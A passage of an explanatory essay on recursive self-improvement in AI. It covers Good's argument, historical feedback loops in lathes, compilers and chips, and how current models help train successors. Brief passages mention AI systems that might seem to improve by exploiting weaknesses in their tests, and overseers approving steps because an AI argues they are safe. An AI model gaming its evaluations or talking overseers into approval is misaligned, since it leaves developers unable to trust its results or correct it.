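# Recursive self-improvement in AI, compared with ordinary tools

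## What recursive self-improvement means and how an AI model is made

Recursive self-improvement (RSI) is a process in which an AI system helps make a better AI system, which is then better at helping make the next one. A microwave oven, however well it heats food, does not help engineers design next year's oven. But making AI systems takes a great deal of software, so a developer can use an AI system that writes software to help build its successor. The successor is the next AI system the developer trains, usually a new model rather than an edited copy of the old one.

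Most of the interest in RSI, and nearly all of the alarm, comes from what might happen if the process repeated many times. The hypothesis that this would greatly increase AI capabilities in a short time is called the "intelligence explosion" and dates from the 1960s.

### Good's argument

I. J. Good, an early computer scientist and contemporary of Alan Turing, published the idea in 1965. The computer scientist Yampolskiy (2015), in *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software*, quotes the passage, which is only three sentences long. Laid out as an argument, it goes like this:

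1. An ultraintelligent machine is, by definition, one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any human, however clever.
2. Designing machines is one of those activities.
3. Therefore an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines.
4. Therefore there would "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion, which would leave human intelligence far behind.

Good concludes that "the first ultraintelligent machine is the last invention that man need ever make".

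Good's reasoning is sound enough for the first round of improvement, but not for later ones. If the first ultraintelligent machine is the best that people can build, and it far surpasses them at design, then it can improve on their best design, which is itself. But no human designed the second machine, so being better than humans at design doesn't imply that it can improve on its own design. To do that, it would have to be a better designer than the first machine by enough to overcome whatever makes the next design harder. Good writes "unquestionably" but gives no argument that it would be, or that each round would take less time than the one before.

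The philosopher David Chalmers filled the gap in 2010 with an assumption he called the proportionality thesis. *Definitions of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, 2026), a collection of dated quotations, gives his wording: increases in intelligence always lead to proportionate increases in the capacity to design intelligent systems. If that is true, even a machine that can make only a slightly better machine leads, by mathematical induction, to superintelligence after enough generations, though the thesis doesn't imply a date. The assumption can also fail. Yampolskiy's example is a program that rewrites other programs to run faster, applied to its own code. The first pass might speed it up by 20 per cent and the second by 3 per cent, and after a few more passes there is nothing left to gain. His numbers are illustrative, but they show how a system can improve itself repeatedly and then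 stop. In 2015, Yampolskiy considered whether any system can deliberately invent a more capable one to be the fundamental open problem of the field.

Two quantities that Good's definitions leave unspecified, loop gain and generation time, make the missing step measurable. Loop gain is the further percentage improvement that a one per cent improvement produces after one trip round the feedback loop. The effect grows if loop gain is above 1 and dies away if it is below 1. Generation time is how long one trip takes, from one improvement to the next one it makes possible.

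### Three meanings of one term

The phrase "recursive self-improvement" came later, from Eliezer Yudkowsky, then a research fellow at the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence. His *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (2001) has a section on "seed AI", and the abstract of his *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence* (2002) describes recursive self-improvement as an advantage that artificial minds might have over evolved ones. The version published in 2007 defines a seed AI as one designed for "self-understanding, self-modification, and recursive self-improvement". *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) credits him with the distinction that still matters most, between improving a system's capacity to improve and improving only its performance at some task. Recursive self-improvement requires the first. A chess program that gets better at chess does not meet this requirement,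 because being good at chess does not help anyone write chess programs.

People first pictured recursive self-improvement as a program that reads and rewrites its own source code. An encyclopedia entry on the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for AI safety research, suggests that neural networks would have a harder time improving themselves than systems designed for the purpose. But the systems that now contribute to AI research are neural networks, and they mostly do so without rewriting themselves. People still associate the term with the early idea, and they now use it for at least three different things: a program that edits itself, a model that helps to train another model, and a loop that runs without humans.

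Programs that edit themselves exist, in a limited form. *Dalek* (2026) describes one called STOP, in which an "improver" program rewrites other programs to score higher on some measure and then receives its own code as input. The language model doing the rewriting stays the same. Average performance rose from round to round when that model was GPT-4, and fell with weaker models. *Compile Once, Run Cheap* (2026) applies the term RSI to an AI coding agent that wrote and repaired control programs for a simulated robot. Repairing the previous version beat starting afresh in all eight controlled campaigns, by 15 percentage points a round on average, but repair never got the hardest task, stacking three bowls, past its safety test. The robot's program improved, but the paper doesn't claim that the agent's own way of writing such programs did, so by Yudkowsky's test the crucial part is missing.

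A model can help train another model without editing itself. In *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?*, Conitzer (2026) tried this as an ordinary user, asking an AI system in a single prompt to train as large a language model as it could from scratch. The system did so, and when he asked for improvements, it tried and evaluated several, apparently with some success. The resulting small model was far less capable than the one that built it, which Conitzer attributes largely to his limited computing power. His experiment shows that a current system can carry out many of the necessary steps unaided, but not that it can produce something better than itself.

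The third meaning concerns who does the work. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) reserves the term "autonomous recursive self-improvement" for cases where AI systems generate, evaluate and implement successive improvements with limited human direction. It asks anyone who uses the term to specify how much human involvement remains, and where. This can be difficult. Conitzer sat in a working group on RSI at an October 2026 event held by FAR.AI, an AI safety nonprofit, and the group soon ran into borderline cases, such as humans only supplying hardware or only approving the steps that the AI proposes. He worries that people might go on approving a process they no longer understand because the AI argues that it is safe, much as a judge may hesitate to overrule a computer's "high-risk" label on a defendant.

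These features can easily occur separately. Yampolskiy points out that some computer viruses rewrite their own code to escape detection without improving. A model can help to train its successor while people make all the important decisions, and the gains from a fully automated loop could still shrink until progress stops. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) uses the word "self" in a purely structural sense, to mean that AI feeds back into the making of AI.

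### Who means what

Companies pursuing RSI disagree about which of these they mean. In September 2026 the Associated Press reported that some leading developers count any feedback from AI on model improvement as RSI, while others mean AI that works towards improving models fully autonomously (*Will AI models achieve the ability to improve autonomously?*, published in the Los Angeles Times). Among the article's examples, OpenAI wrote that it did not yet know how to reach "full RSI" safely. Elon Musk had said of xAI's Grok models that "every successive model is built by the one before it", but added that the process was not yet fully automated. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, told the AP that a kind of RSI had been going on for years, since people use one generation of models to write code for the systems that create the next.

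So one company can announce that RSI is under way and another that it lies ahead, even if they agree on the facts. According to Cunningham, Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, calls one end of the range "maximalist", where an AI system can design its own successor autonomously, and the other "prosaic", where the productivity of AI companies begins to speed up in a compounding way. Stricter critics count only the maximalist version as RSI. Yang, a researcher cited in Der Spiegel (2026), denies that current practice is genuine RSI because humans still choose which part of the code the AI should improve and the AI is still poor at judging its own results.

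The broad definition seems more useful for following events. Under a strict definition, the answer is "not yet" until it becomes "yes", with no way to describe the progress in between. The drawback of the broad definition is that a reader learns very little from "RSI is happening" without also knowing which work the AI does and whether it speeds anything up.

Researchers have begun to build classifications for that purpose. In *Recursive Self-Improvement and Automated AI Research and Development*, published in October by the American research institute RAND, Sarma, Steratore and colleagues (2026) introduce a taxonomy of RSI-relevant activity that includes systems that do part of the work. They say AI already automates significant parts of AI research, but no disclosed system sets its own research agenda or designs its own successors. They also list information that outsiders need but cannot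 get because no company reports it systematically: the share of the work that is automated, the computing power used for AI-directed experiments, and how much model improvements owe to ideas from AI.

*The Last AI Built by Humans*, a September 2026 preprint by Yi Duan and colleagues, instead grades systems by their capacity for self-improvement. As Live Science's *Could AI ever build itself?* describes it, the scale runs from Level 1 to Level 5. Humans lead development at the lower levels. At higher levels, systems become increasingly able to identify their own weaknesses and decide how to address them, and eventually they make "meta-improvements", which improve the way they improve. This is Yudkowsky's criterion, but here it appears near the top of the scale rather than as the minimum requirement. Kayla Blomquist of the University of Oxford concluded that if responsibility passes from humans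 to AI gradually, there may never be an obvious last model built by humans.

Peter Bentley, a professor of digital biology at University College London, told Live Science that the prospect was "nonsense", since a system cannot recursively self-improve unless it can also enhance its own training and hardware and test itself exhaustively in the real world. His point about testing is serious, and the preprint acknowledges that a system might appear to improve by exploiting weaknesses in its tests. His hardware requirement is stricter than most definitions. A system can still improve itself recursively on chips made by other people, though it may do so more slowly.

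### The making of a frontier model

AI R&D is the research and engineering that produce new AI models. The large developers follow a fairly standard sequence of steps, although their teams work on several at once and often return to earlier ones.

Making an AI model starts with designing it. A large language model is a very long calculation whose results depend on billions of adjustable numbers called weights. Designers choose the form of the calculation, the number of weights and the settings for training, such as how far a single correction may move the weights. Training then sets the values of the weights. Design mostly takes researchers' time. To help choose a model's size, researchers use a scaling law, a measured regularity that relates a model's prediction error to its size, data and training compute. They fit a curve to the results of small models and use it to estimate the error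 of a large one before paying to train it.

Engineers next collect data, including web pages, books, program code, licensed collections and, increasingly, text generated by earlier models. Chen, Wang and Qu (2026), in *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, count training on self-generated data as one way AI systems take part in their own improvement. Engineers remove duplicates and rubbish and decide how much of each kind of data to include. This work requires their time, some computing, and money for licences and for experts who write examples.

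In pretraining, the model repeatedly predicts the next fragment of text, called a token. The training program compares each prediction with the token that actually follows and shifts every weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. For many models, pretraining is the largest part of training compute, the total calculation used to train the model. A common rule of thumb is six operations per weight per token, two to make the prediction and four to work out the correction. A model with 100 billion weights and 10 trillion tokens of text therefore needs about 6 × 10²⁴ operations, which occupies thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months. Human labour is small by comparison, though engineers have to keep the run from failing.

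Pretraining produces a model that continues text, and reinforcement learning then trains that model to solve problems. The model makes many attempts at a task, such as writing a program that passes certain tests. A grader scores the attempts, and training makes the model more likely to take the kinds of steps that led to high scores. This process uses compute for the attempts and the training updates, as well as tasks with trustworthy graders, which people or other models have to produce.

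Researchers run trial experiments throughout this process. RAND's *How AI Can Automate AI Research and Development* (2024) observes that AI progress comes mostly from experiment rather than theory, so companies have to build many prototypes to test new ideas. A typical trial trains two small models that differ in a single respect and compares their errors. If the change helps, researchers repeat the trial at a larger size, where many promising changes stop helping. Transformer's *When AI starts writing itself* describes the daily work as a painstaking process of adjusting settings, running thousands of tests, and comparing outputs. According to Hyperdimensional's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)*, much of this work is software engineering, which is why an AI system that can program can take part in it.

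Experiment compute is the computation used for these trial runs. It draws on the same limited supply of chips as training compute. Either experiment compute or researchers' time can become a bottleneck, an input or step that holds back the whole process however much the rest improves. Economists measure how strongly an output depends on an input by its elasticity, the percentage by which the output changes when the input changes by 1 per cent. If 10 per cent more experiment compute made research go 4 per cent faster, the elasticity would be about 0.4.

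Successful trials add up to algorithmic progress, which means better methods that yield the same capability from less compute, or more capability from the same compute. If a new method needs 3 × 10²⁴ operations to reach a capability that used to take 6 × 10²⁴, efficiency has doubled. A developer can also get a better model by buying more chips and changing nothing else. Yampolskiy does not count that as recursive improvement, because a system that only receives more hardware has not become better at improving itself.

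Evaluation comes next, though in practice it also happens throughout training. Testers run the model on benchmarks, which are standard sets of problems, and probe it for dangerous abilities and behaviour. A capability index such as the Epoch Capabilities Index combines many benchmarks into one score per model. Developers have to test a model because they cannot tell what it will do by inspecting its weights. Interpretability research, which tries to explain a model's behaviour from its internal computations, cannot yet replace testing. Evaluation takes compute and much skilled human time, and developers use the results to decide whether to release the model or train it further.

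On release, the developer copies the weights to the servers that answer users' requests, or publishes them for others to run. The weights normally stay fixed after that, and conversations don't change them. A chatbot that remembers its users relies on other software to store notes and add them to the model's input as text. To change the model itself, the developer has to train again, so RSI in present-day AI looks little like a program rewriting itself overnight. Improvements in the current model can affect the next model's weights only through new designs, data, trials and training runs. The loop's generation time is the time those steps take, less any time the developer saves by using a new model internally before its release.

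## Which tools help to make their own successors

In August 2025 Colin Cornaby published a satire of AI forecasts in which a restaurant owner marvels at how far microwave ovens have come in the few years since their release. In the passage quoted in Conffab's *In the Future All Food Will Be Cooked in a Microwave* (2025), today's microwave can cook a frozen burrito, tomorrow's will cook a whole Thanksgiving dinner, and in ten years one may even be able to "run the country". Conffab, a site that hosts conference talks for software developers, takes the joke to be about generative AI in programming. Its editors are fairly keen on generative AI, but they think the satire describes some of its boosters accurately.

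### What the microwave comparison gets right

A forecaster who extrapolated the microwave oven's early trends in price and popularity would have predicted both quite well. According to *Reconsidering the microwave* (2025), a historical review, the first commercial model of 1947 stood five and a half feet tall, weighed over 750 pounds and cost about $5,000. Twenty years later, Americans could buy a countertop model for $495, about a tenth of the original price and even less after adjusting for inflation. By 1975 microwave ovens were outselling gas ranges, and today about 90 per cent of American households own one.

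The range of things a microwave cooks well did not grow in the same way. Microwaves still heat unevenly, and they still don't brown meat, a limit an engineer can work out from how the oven heats food. The review quotes the food historian Warren Belasco, who said the excitement settled down once consumers noticed that a toaster oven was better at baking, broiling and browning. Manufacturers have since solved part of the problem by building a conventional oven into the same box.

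Some people really did hold the restaurant owner's view. Marie T. Smith, who wrote *Microwave Cooking for One*, had not owned a stove since the early 1970s. According to a passage from Malmesbury's essay *My journey to the microwave alternate timeline*, reproduced on the link blog skybrian, she expected the microwave to replace the stove just as the stove had replaced the campfire. Stoves did replace campfires, but she could not tell from that whether microwaves would replace stoves.

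Cornaby is right that rapid early progress may not continue, and that a product can improve in price or size without being able to do more. This counts against any AI forecast based only on a rising curve.

Engineers made the microwave smaller and cheaper without using microwaves to do it. Many AI forecasts rest on the claim that AI is different because AI systems do some of the work of making the next ones. That claim might be wrong, or true and unimportant, but it can't be tested against the history of the microwave, which had no such feedback loop. Some other products did help to make their own successors.

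### A test for feedback loops

Three questions separate the products that could speed up their own development from those that could not:

1. Does the product perform a step in making its successor?
2. Does a better product do that step better?
3. Does that step limit the whole process?

"Perform a step" has to exclude earning money, because money pays for the same engineers whichever product earned it. Otherwise, nearly every successful product would count as helping to make its successor. A popular microwave, for example, brings in revenue that its manufacturer can spend on engineers for the next model.

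How much a better product helps to make its successor depends on how much it improves a step in the process, multiplied by how much that step limits the process. Suppose that a computer chip which is 1 per cent faster runs chip-design simulations 1 per cent faster, and that engineers spend a fifth of each project waiting for those simulations. The project then finishes about 0.2 per cent sooner. Loop gain would be well below 1 unless such small time savings somehow led to much larger improvements in the chip. Even an infinitely fast computer would save these engineers only a fifth of their time.

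The microwave performs no step at all, so for it the other two questions don't arise.

### Machine tools

Machine tools such as lathes cut the metal parts of other machines, including other machine tools. At the beginning of the eighteenth century, metal was so hard to cut precisely that every nut and bolt was unique, according to *Machines to Make Machines*, a chapter in a history of Western innovation. Machinists had lathes but guided the cutting tool by hand. Linda Hall Library's *Henry Maudslay* explains that a nut that fitted one screw would probably not fit any other.

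By about 1797 the English machinist Henry Maudslay had perfected a lathe that held the cutting tool in a sliding rest instead of the machinist's hand. A long threaded rod, the lead screw, drew the rest along as the workpiece turned, and so set the spacing of the new thread. A good lead screw could therefore help to make many more good screws, some of them for other lathes. A surviving machine of about 1800 works to within several thousandths of an inch. The Henry Ford's *Maudslay Production Lathe, circa 1800* credits this machine with enabling Maudslay's company to make tools and engines to unprecedented standards, and with preparing the way for still higher precision.

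An older machine is a more literal example of a tool that helps make its successors. *Screw-Thread Cutting by the Master-Screw Method since 1480* (Battison, 1966) describes a brass thread-cutting lathe about a foot long, signed by one of the Wetschgis, a family of gunsmiths in Augsburg. Battison, a curator at the Smithsonian, tried cutting new screws on it. Because the threads on the lathe's own screws fade out gradually, he concluded that the maker had apparently cut them by the same method.

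Lathes did one step in making other lathes, and better lathes did that step better. But Battison also points out that Maudslay's lathe can only transfer to the work the accuracy its builder put into it. A new screw cut on it is at best as accurate as the lathe's own lead screw, and any wobble makes it worse, so a chain of lathes that only copied would never gain in precision. Machinists had to get the extra accuracy from methods that don't require a more accurate original. For example, they can make flat surfaces by scraping three metal plates against one another in turn until every pair fits however it is rotated, which is possible only if all three are flat.

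People devised those methods and carried them from one shop to the next. The Linda Hall Library counts training the next generation of tool designers among Maudslay's claims to fame. Richard Roberts, a former employee of his, went on to develop his own machine tools.

Precision was not always what kept machine tools from producing better ones. Battison found a sliding tool support, of the kind usually credited to Maudslay, in a 1483 drawing of a screw-cutting lathe, though its blade was for cutting wood. A popular book by Besson showed another in 1569. The idea was therefore available for three centuries before Maudslay used it, and Battison thinks that expanding industry, which demanded more versatile machines, created the conditions for what followed. By the 1820s Britain was the world's main producer and exporter of machinery. Using machine tools to make better ones probably contributed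 a good deal to that, but it took decades, and it had done very little for a long time before.

### The design has to come from somewhere

The mathematician John von Neumann used the machine tool to introduce a more general puzzle in lectures in December 1949, published in 1966 as *Theory of Self-Reproducing Automata*. A machine tool, he said, is more complicated than the parts it makes. By "complication" he meant how difficult and involved a thing's operations can be, rather than how involved the thing itself is. In general, a machine that builds another must contain a complete description of it and rules for building it, so one would expect each generation to be simpler than the last, yet living things have descended from far simpler ones.

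Von Neumann designed, on paper, a machine that floats among a practically unlimited supply of simple parts, reads a coded description of any other machine, and assembles that machine from the parts around it. A second machine copies descriptions. If the two were joined and given a description of the combination, they could build another machine like themselves and pass on the instructions. Von Neumann concluded that machines below a critical size can make only simpler machines, while above that size construction "can become explosive", as each machine makes others more capable than itself. He guessed that the threshold lay in the millions of parts, but admitted that he had no good estimate and that all of this would stay vague until someone defined complication correctly.

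Von Neumann's argument shows that nothing in logic stops a machine from making a more capable machine, and it is often read as an early forecast of an intelligence explosion. But his builder makes only what the description specifies, so someone or something has to supply a better description to get a better machine. Mutation and natural selection do this in evolution, over a very long time, and Maudslay did it in his workshop. A lathe could take over more and more of the cutting but none of the design, which seems to be the main reason machine tools improved steadily and never at a runaway pace.

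### Compilers

A compiler translates code written by people into instructions that a processor carries out. Programmers often write a compiler in the language it translates, so that they can use the current version to build the next one. No physical tool comes closer to the early picture of a program that improves itself.

Suppose version 2 of a compiler produces programs that run 10 per cent faster than those from version 1. The programmers first translate version 2's code with version 1. The resulting compiler produces faster programs but runs at the old speed, because version 1 translated it. They then use it to translate its own code again, and the new copy runs 10 per cent faster too. A third pass gains nothing, because it applies the same rules to the same code and so produces the same file. The standard build of GCC, a widely used free compiler, uses this to check for faults. It goes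 through three such passes and compares the last two results, which should be identical.

A compiler can improve itself only once by compiling its own code, whereas the self-rewriting program Yampolskiy imagines can improve itself for a few rounds. Further gains in the compiler depend on a programmer thinking of a better translation rule. A faster compiler helps that programmer slightly by shortening the wait between writing code and testing it, but compiling was seldom the slow part of the work.

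Programmers use other aids besides compilers. *The Intelligence Explosion Is Happening Now*, the transcript of a talk, mentions software that automatically rearranges code to make it more readable and easier to improve, without changing what it does. Programmers would otherwise do this work themselves. But at the time of the talk, machines were not yet expert programmers, and people still did the difficult part of the job.

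### Computer chips

Chips are a stronger case because, according to the same talk, nobody could design a modern processor without computers. In 2010, the software engineer Ramez Naam described the loop at Intel. Faster chips make the company's own computers more powerful, so those computers can run more sophisticated simulations and the design software can do more of the work for the many hundreds of people working on each chip. The next chips are then faster again. Chips therefore perform a step in making their successors, better chips perform it better, and the process would stop without it.

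The chip industry also has the best figures. Under Moore's law, the density of components on a chip doubles about every two years. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020) estimated how much research it took to maintain that pace, treating growth as the number of researchers multiplied by the productivity of each. They found that the effective number of researchers behind each doubling had risen more than 18-fold since the early 1970s, so each researcher contributed about an eighteenth as much to a doubling as before. To keep the pace constant over those roughly 45 years, research effort had to double about every eleven years.

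During this period, the researchers' computers improved at the rate of Moore's law. If the feedback loop had been strong enough to drive progress by itself, a fixed number of engineers with ever better computers could have kept the doublings coming. Instead, the industry had to keep hiring. Better computers may still have helped a great deal. Without them, the industry might have needed 100 times as many people, or might have stalled, and the 18-fold increase doesn't show which. It does show that the loop fell well short of offsetting the growing difficulty of the work, even in the industry where one would most expect it to run away.

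One objection is that the growing difficulty comes from the choice of measure. Equitable Growth's *Must-Read*, a comment posted by a Washington research organisation, counts 25 doublings of chip density since the early 1970s, an increase of about 32 million times. The next doubling would add as much density as all the previous ones combined, so it would be expected to take more people. Measured in components added rather than percentage growth, each researcher now achieves nearly two million times as much on these figures.

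The objection to the word "harder" is fair, but a feedback loop depends on percentage growth. A designer whose computer is twice as fast must make the next one twice as fast again to keep up the pace, and adding the same number of components as last time will not achieve that. Bloom and colleagues also found declining research productivity across various other industries, products and firms, most of which have no feedback loop as direct as the one in chips.

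### Has AI changed anything?

The writer Magnus Vinding concludes from cases like these that the most advanced tools have always helped to build the next ones, so machines that build machines are "not as revolutionary as it might seem" (*When Machines Improve Machines*, 2020, an excerpt from his book *Reflections on Intelligence*). His claim is more modest than the claim that AI adds nothing new in kind, though people sometimes read it that way.

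Human ingenuity plays many roles in designing new machines, but it is only one component of a large system. Other components are already superhuman. Designers in nearly every field depend on computers for calculations that no person could make. So superhuman abilities have been helping to build superhuman abilities for some time, and the result has been continued growth without an abrupt explosion. Those who expect an explosion once machines can program AI better than people seem to assume that human software engineers are by far the main bottleneck, which Vinding doubts. Even if they were, a million times as many of them would soon run into other bottlenecks, such as hardware production and energy. Whether intelligence can explode then depends on whether the whole economy can. Vinding accepts that economic growth has sharply accelerated before, but thinks recent trends give reason for scepticism.

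Vinding takes the Intel example from Naam, who went further and called companies like Intel and Google self-improving superintelligences, made up of people and computers working together. Their growth slowed as they got larger, and Naam concluded that positive feedback eventually meets negative feedback. The evidence from Google is weaker than the evidence from chips, though, because Naam measured Google's growth in revenue, employees and servers. That growth can slow for lack of customers even while the company's engineers are getting better at their jobs.

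The usual reply is that nearly all of this history is correct but does not carry over to AI. In each earlier case, the machine took over some task but did not replace the researchers. The three-plate method came from people rather than from Maudslay's lathe, people devise the translation rules in GCC, and Intel's computers freed engineers from calculation so that they could spend more time on design. Chip engineers in 2015 had much better computers than those in 1971 but were presumably no cleverer. An AI system that could do the researchers' own work would replace the one input that every earlier loop still needed from people. Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon, whom Vinding quotes as the opposing view, wrote in 2012 that when such a machine improves itself, it improves "the intelligence that does the improving".

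AI systems can also be copied. A human researcher takes more than twenty years to raise and educate, and the chip industry spent about 45 years increasing its research effort 18-fold. A developer can copy a trained model's weights in minutes or hours, and each copy is as skilled as the original, but the copies need chips to run on. To get 18 times as much work from the model, the developer would need 18 times as many chips, a version that uses an eighteenth of the computing power for each task, or a combination, such as six times as many chips and a third of the computing power per task. None of these is easy, but any of them could plausibly take much less than 45 years.

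I accept most of the reply's history, but researchers were not the only scarce input in every earlier case. The screw-cutting lathe existed for 300 years before industry wanted it. A million copies of one researcher are also not the same as a million different researchers. If the original is bad at telling which experiments are worth running, every copy will be too, and they may all make the same mistake at once. But the reply's central distinction between better tools for researchers and more researchers holds, and all the historical evidence of loops that didn't lead to runaway improvement comes from better tools.

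### What each side needs to be true

Any one of three scenarios would be enough to make Vinding's conclusion right. AI might continue to do parts of the researchers' work while people still do some scarce part, such as deciding what to try next. The AI system would then be like the Intel computer, very useful but without changing the pattern. Or AI might do all of the work, but chips, energy or the time that experiments take could limit research almost as much as a shortage of researchers did. Or ideas might become harder to find so quickly that even a huge increase in research effort would only keep progress steady, as it did in the chip industry.

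The reply depends on three further conditions. AI systems have to do nearly all of what researchers do, including exercising judgement, because whatever work they leave to people becomes the new limit. Research has to make good use of the extra labour without a matching increase in hardware. And each improvement has to add enough research capacity to outweigh the extra difficulty of the next one. None of these conditions is absurd, but the chip industry's record is a reason not to take the last one for granted. RAND's finding that no disclosed system sets its own research agenda suggests that the first does not yet hold.

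Both sides could also be partly right, since they disagree more about when other bottlenecks would take hold than about whether they exist. Vinding says "soon", but how soon matters a great deal. If AI made research ten times faster for three months before a shortage of chips or energy slowed it down again, the world would get two and a half years of progress in that time. If the same speed lasted three years, the world would get thirty years of progress.

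## What AI systems now do in building the next AI systems

AI could break the pattern set by lathes and chips only if it can do most of a researcher's job. It now does far more of some parts of that job than others. In June 2026 Epoch AI, a research organisation that measures trends in AI, listed more than sixty AI R&D tasks in six categories and rated how far current AI automates each one, on a scale from 0 to 5.

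Most of the figures on actual use come from Anthropic and OpenAI, which measured their own staff using their own products. A high figure may impress investors but alarm governments, so it isn't obvious whether a company would be tempted to overstate or understate it.

### Writing code

By May 2026, Anthropic's model Claude was writing more than 80 per cent of the code that engineers accepted into the company's shared codebase. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, the share was in the low single digits before February 2025, when the company released a preview of Claude Code, a tool that lets the model edit files and run programs.

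Anthropic counts the lines of code that its records attribute to Claude. Its leaders have publicly estimated 90 per cent or more, but their estimates include scripts and experimental code. The company considers the figure from its records conservative, because the records have gaps and some of the remaining lines come from other software rather than from people. But a line count gives a line in a routine test the same weight as one that determines how a model learns, so 80 per cent of the lines could be much less than 80 per cent of the difficult work.

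Engineers now delegate some debugging to Claude. When a routine upgrade began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs, an engineer gave Claude some text and access to the computers. In about two hours, Claude tested settings one by one, found the obscure debugging option responsible and confirmed a fix. Anthropic estimates that this would normally take two to three days. On its most open-ended coding tasks, Claude's success rate rose by 50 percentage points in six months, to 76 per cent in May 2026. Another copy of Claude judged whether each session had succeeded. Engineers chose which tasks to hand over, so part of the rise could come from changes in what they asked for.

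People still set the goals and review the results, though AI now does some of the reviewing. At Anthropic, an automated Claude reviewer reads proposed code changes before they merge. Anthropic tested this reviewer on old code and found that it would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai. Human review has still become a bottleneck there because Claude writes code faster than people can read it.

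OpenAI reports a similar shift in who does the work. In mid-August 2026, its research organisation ran AI agents (models that use software tools to carry out tasks) for 3.1 workdays for every workday of human labour (OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026)). This measures running time, so an agent that works for eight hours and fails still counts as a full day. eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* points out that the figure shows how much work OpenAI hands to agents, not how many researchers they could replace. The decline of office hours is perhaps more convincing evidence. Several OpenAI teams used to hold them for researchers whose experiments had broken, but attendance has fallen this year and one team has stopped holding them.

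### Speeding up the programs that run on chips

The code that researchers usually write relies on kernels, low-level programs that specify how a chip carries out an operation such as multiplying two large tables of numbers. They determine how to divide the work and when to fetch each piece of data. Training repeats these operations so many times that even a small saving in time is valuable. A computer can check whether a new kernel gives the right answer and measure how long it takes, so an AI system can try many versions without a person judging each one.

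In Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve (2025), a language model proposes changes to a program and an automatic grader scores the result. *A-Evolve-Training* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2026) describes this process. AlphaEvolve searches for better algorithms of several kinds, including hardware-level code, and has found a faster method of matrix multiplication. People still choose the program to improve and write the grader.

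Anthropic tests each new Claude model by giving it code that trains a small AI model and asking it to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing the same correctness checks. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times as fast on average, and in April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast. A skilled human researcher needs four to eight hours to make the code 4 times as fast.

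Anthropic warns that the 52-fold speedup depends heavily on how much room for improvement the starting code leaves. Engineers have presumably already removed most of the obvious waste from the code that trains Claude, so the result does not mean that Anthropic can now train its models 52 times faster. The comparison between models is more informative, because they all started from the same code. The newer model achieved about 17 times the speedup of the older one. The comparison with people is weaker, because Anthropic gives the time a person needs to reach a 4-fold speedup, and we can't tell from that how far a good engineer would get in a month.

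### Producing and grading training data

Post-training is the training that follows pretraining, including reinforcement learning, and much of the work is preparing examples. *EvoMaster* (2026) describes an agent post-training a small Google model with 4 billion weights. The agent had to improve the model's score on GPQA, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions, without training it on those questions. It read the grading program, collected other multiple-choice questions and trained the model on them. The trained model scored zero on a sample of 20 questions because it had learned to copy out the instructions instead of answering. The agent found the fault, changed the format of its examples and trained again.

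The final model scored 30 per cent on GPQA. The questions have four options, so guessing would score about 25 per cent. With a standard error of about 2 points, the model was probably doing slightly better than chance. The agent carried out the whole procedure and corrected its own mistake, but it did not produce a good model.

Large developers also appear to use AI for this work. In July 2026 OpenAI advertised that its GPT-5.6 Sol model had helped post-train a smaller model, Luna, and saved researchers several weeks. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) notes that OpenAI's 81-page document about the models does not mention this contribution, so outsiders cannot tell which parts of the job the model did.

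Models also grade answers for qualities that no simple program can check, such as whether a reply flatters the user. This saves people a lot of time, but they still have to decide what a good answer is and check that the grader's scores match their own judgment. A grader may be prone to the same mistakes as the model it grades, in which case training would reinforce them.

### Improving the model or the software around it

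An AI agent is a model plus the surrounding software, often called a harness, that supplies the model with instructions, tools and stored notes. AI can help improve either part, and people call both self-improvement.

*Training Agents to Evolve with Their Harness* (2026) describes changes to the harness, but not the model, of an agent that runs a digital avatar. An AI system grouped the agent's failures, diagnosed them and proposed edits to its prompts, skills and tools, and a developer decided which edits to keep. Accuracy rose from about 82 to 93 per cent over two rounds. Two further rounds added rules for rare cases and made the agent worse on at least one measure, so the developers went back to the second-round version.

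Shi and colleagues, at Amazon, built a system that improves the model itself. Its agents post-trained Nemotron, an NVIDIA model with 30 billion weights, for a public competition in solving logic puzzles. Engineers first built and checked a working training setup, which scored 0.80 on the competition's leaderboard. The agents then worked for several weeks without human intervention, in four rounds:

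1. Eight identical agents each copied the original setup. One ran it unchanged, to show how much scores vary by chance, and each of the others explored a different kind of change, such as a new mix of data.
2. The agents edited the code and data, launched the training runs, fixed whatever broke and tested the resulting models.
3. Another agent summarised the results, and a supervising agent used the summary to write the search instructions for the next round.

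The best model scored 0.86, against 0.87 for the best human entry, and ranked eighth among roughly 4,000 entries. The agents closed 0.06 of the 0.07 gap between the engineers' starting setup and the best human entry.

In the third round, the agents raised the score on the internal test they used to choose between changes from 0.84 to 0.93, largely by training on equation puzzles, where the model looked weak. The leaderboard score rose only from 0.84 to 0.85. The supervising agent then told the others to look for changes that might lower the internal score but raise the leaderboard score. In the fourth round, the internal score fell to 0.89 and the leaderboard score reached 0.86.

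Shi and colleagues regard this as a discovery, because the system changed what it counted as evidence. This is impressive for software, but people had made it easier by giving the supervising agent rules that it could not edit, which already required it to treat the leaderboard as authoritative and to watch the gap between the two scores. It also happened in only one campaign. The score of 0.86 probably slightly overstates how well the model would do on fresh puzzles, because the agents used leaderboard scores to guide their search.

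The improved Nemotron model did not replace the agents that trained it, so this was only one step of a feedback loop. Research agents could start using a better harness immediately, without weeks of training. Kirgis and colleagues gave Claude Fable 5 the logs of their agents' failed pilot runs and asked it to improve the harness. It made sweeping changes based on a single example and did not fix the main problems.

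### Running experiments

In September 2026 OpenAI announced that, by its own measurements, it had built an "automated research intern". It uses the term for a system that works under human direction on clearly specified research tasks, some of which would take a skilled researcher a few days.

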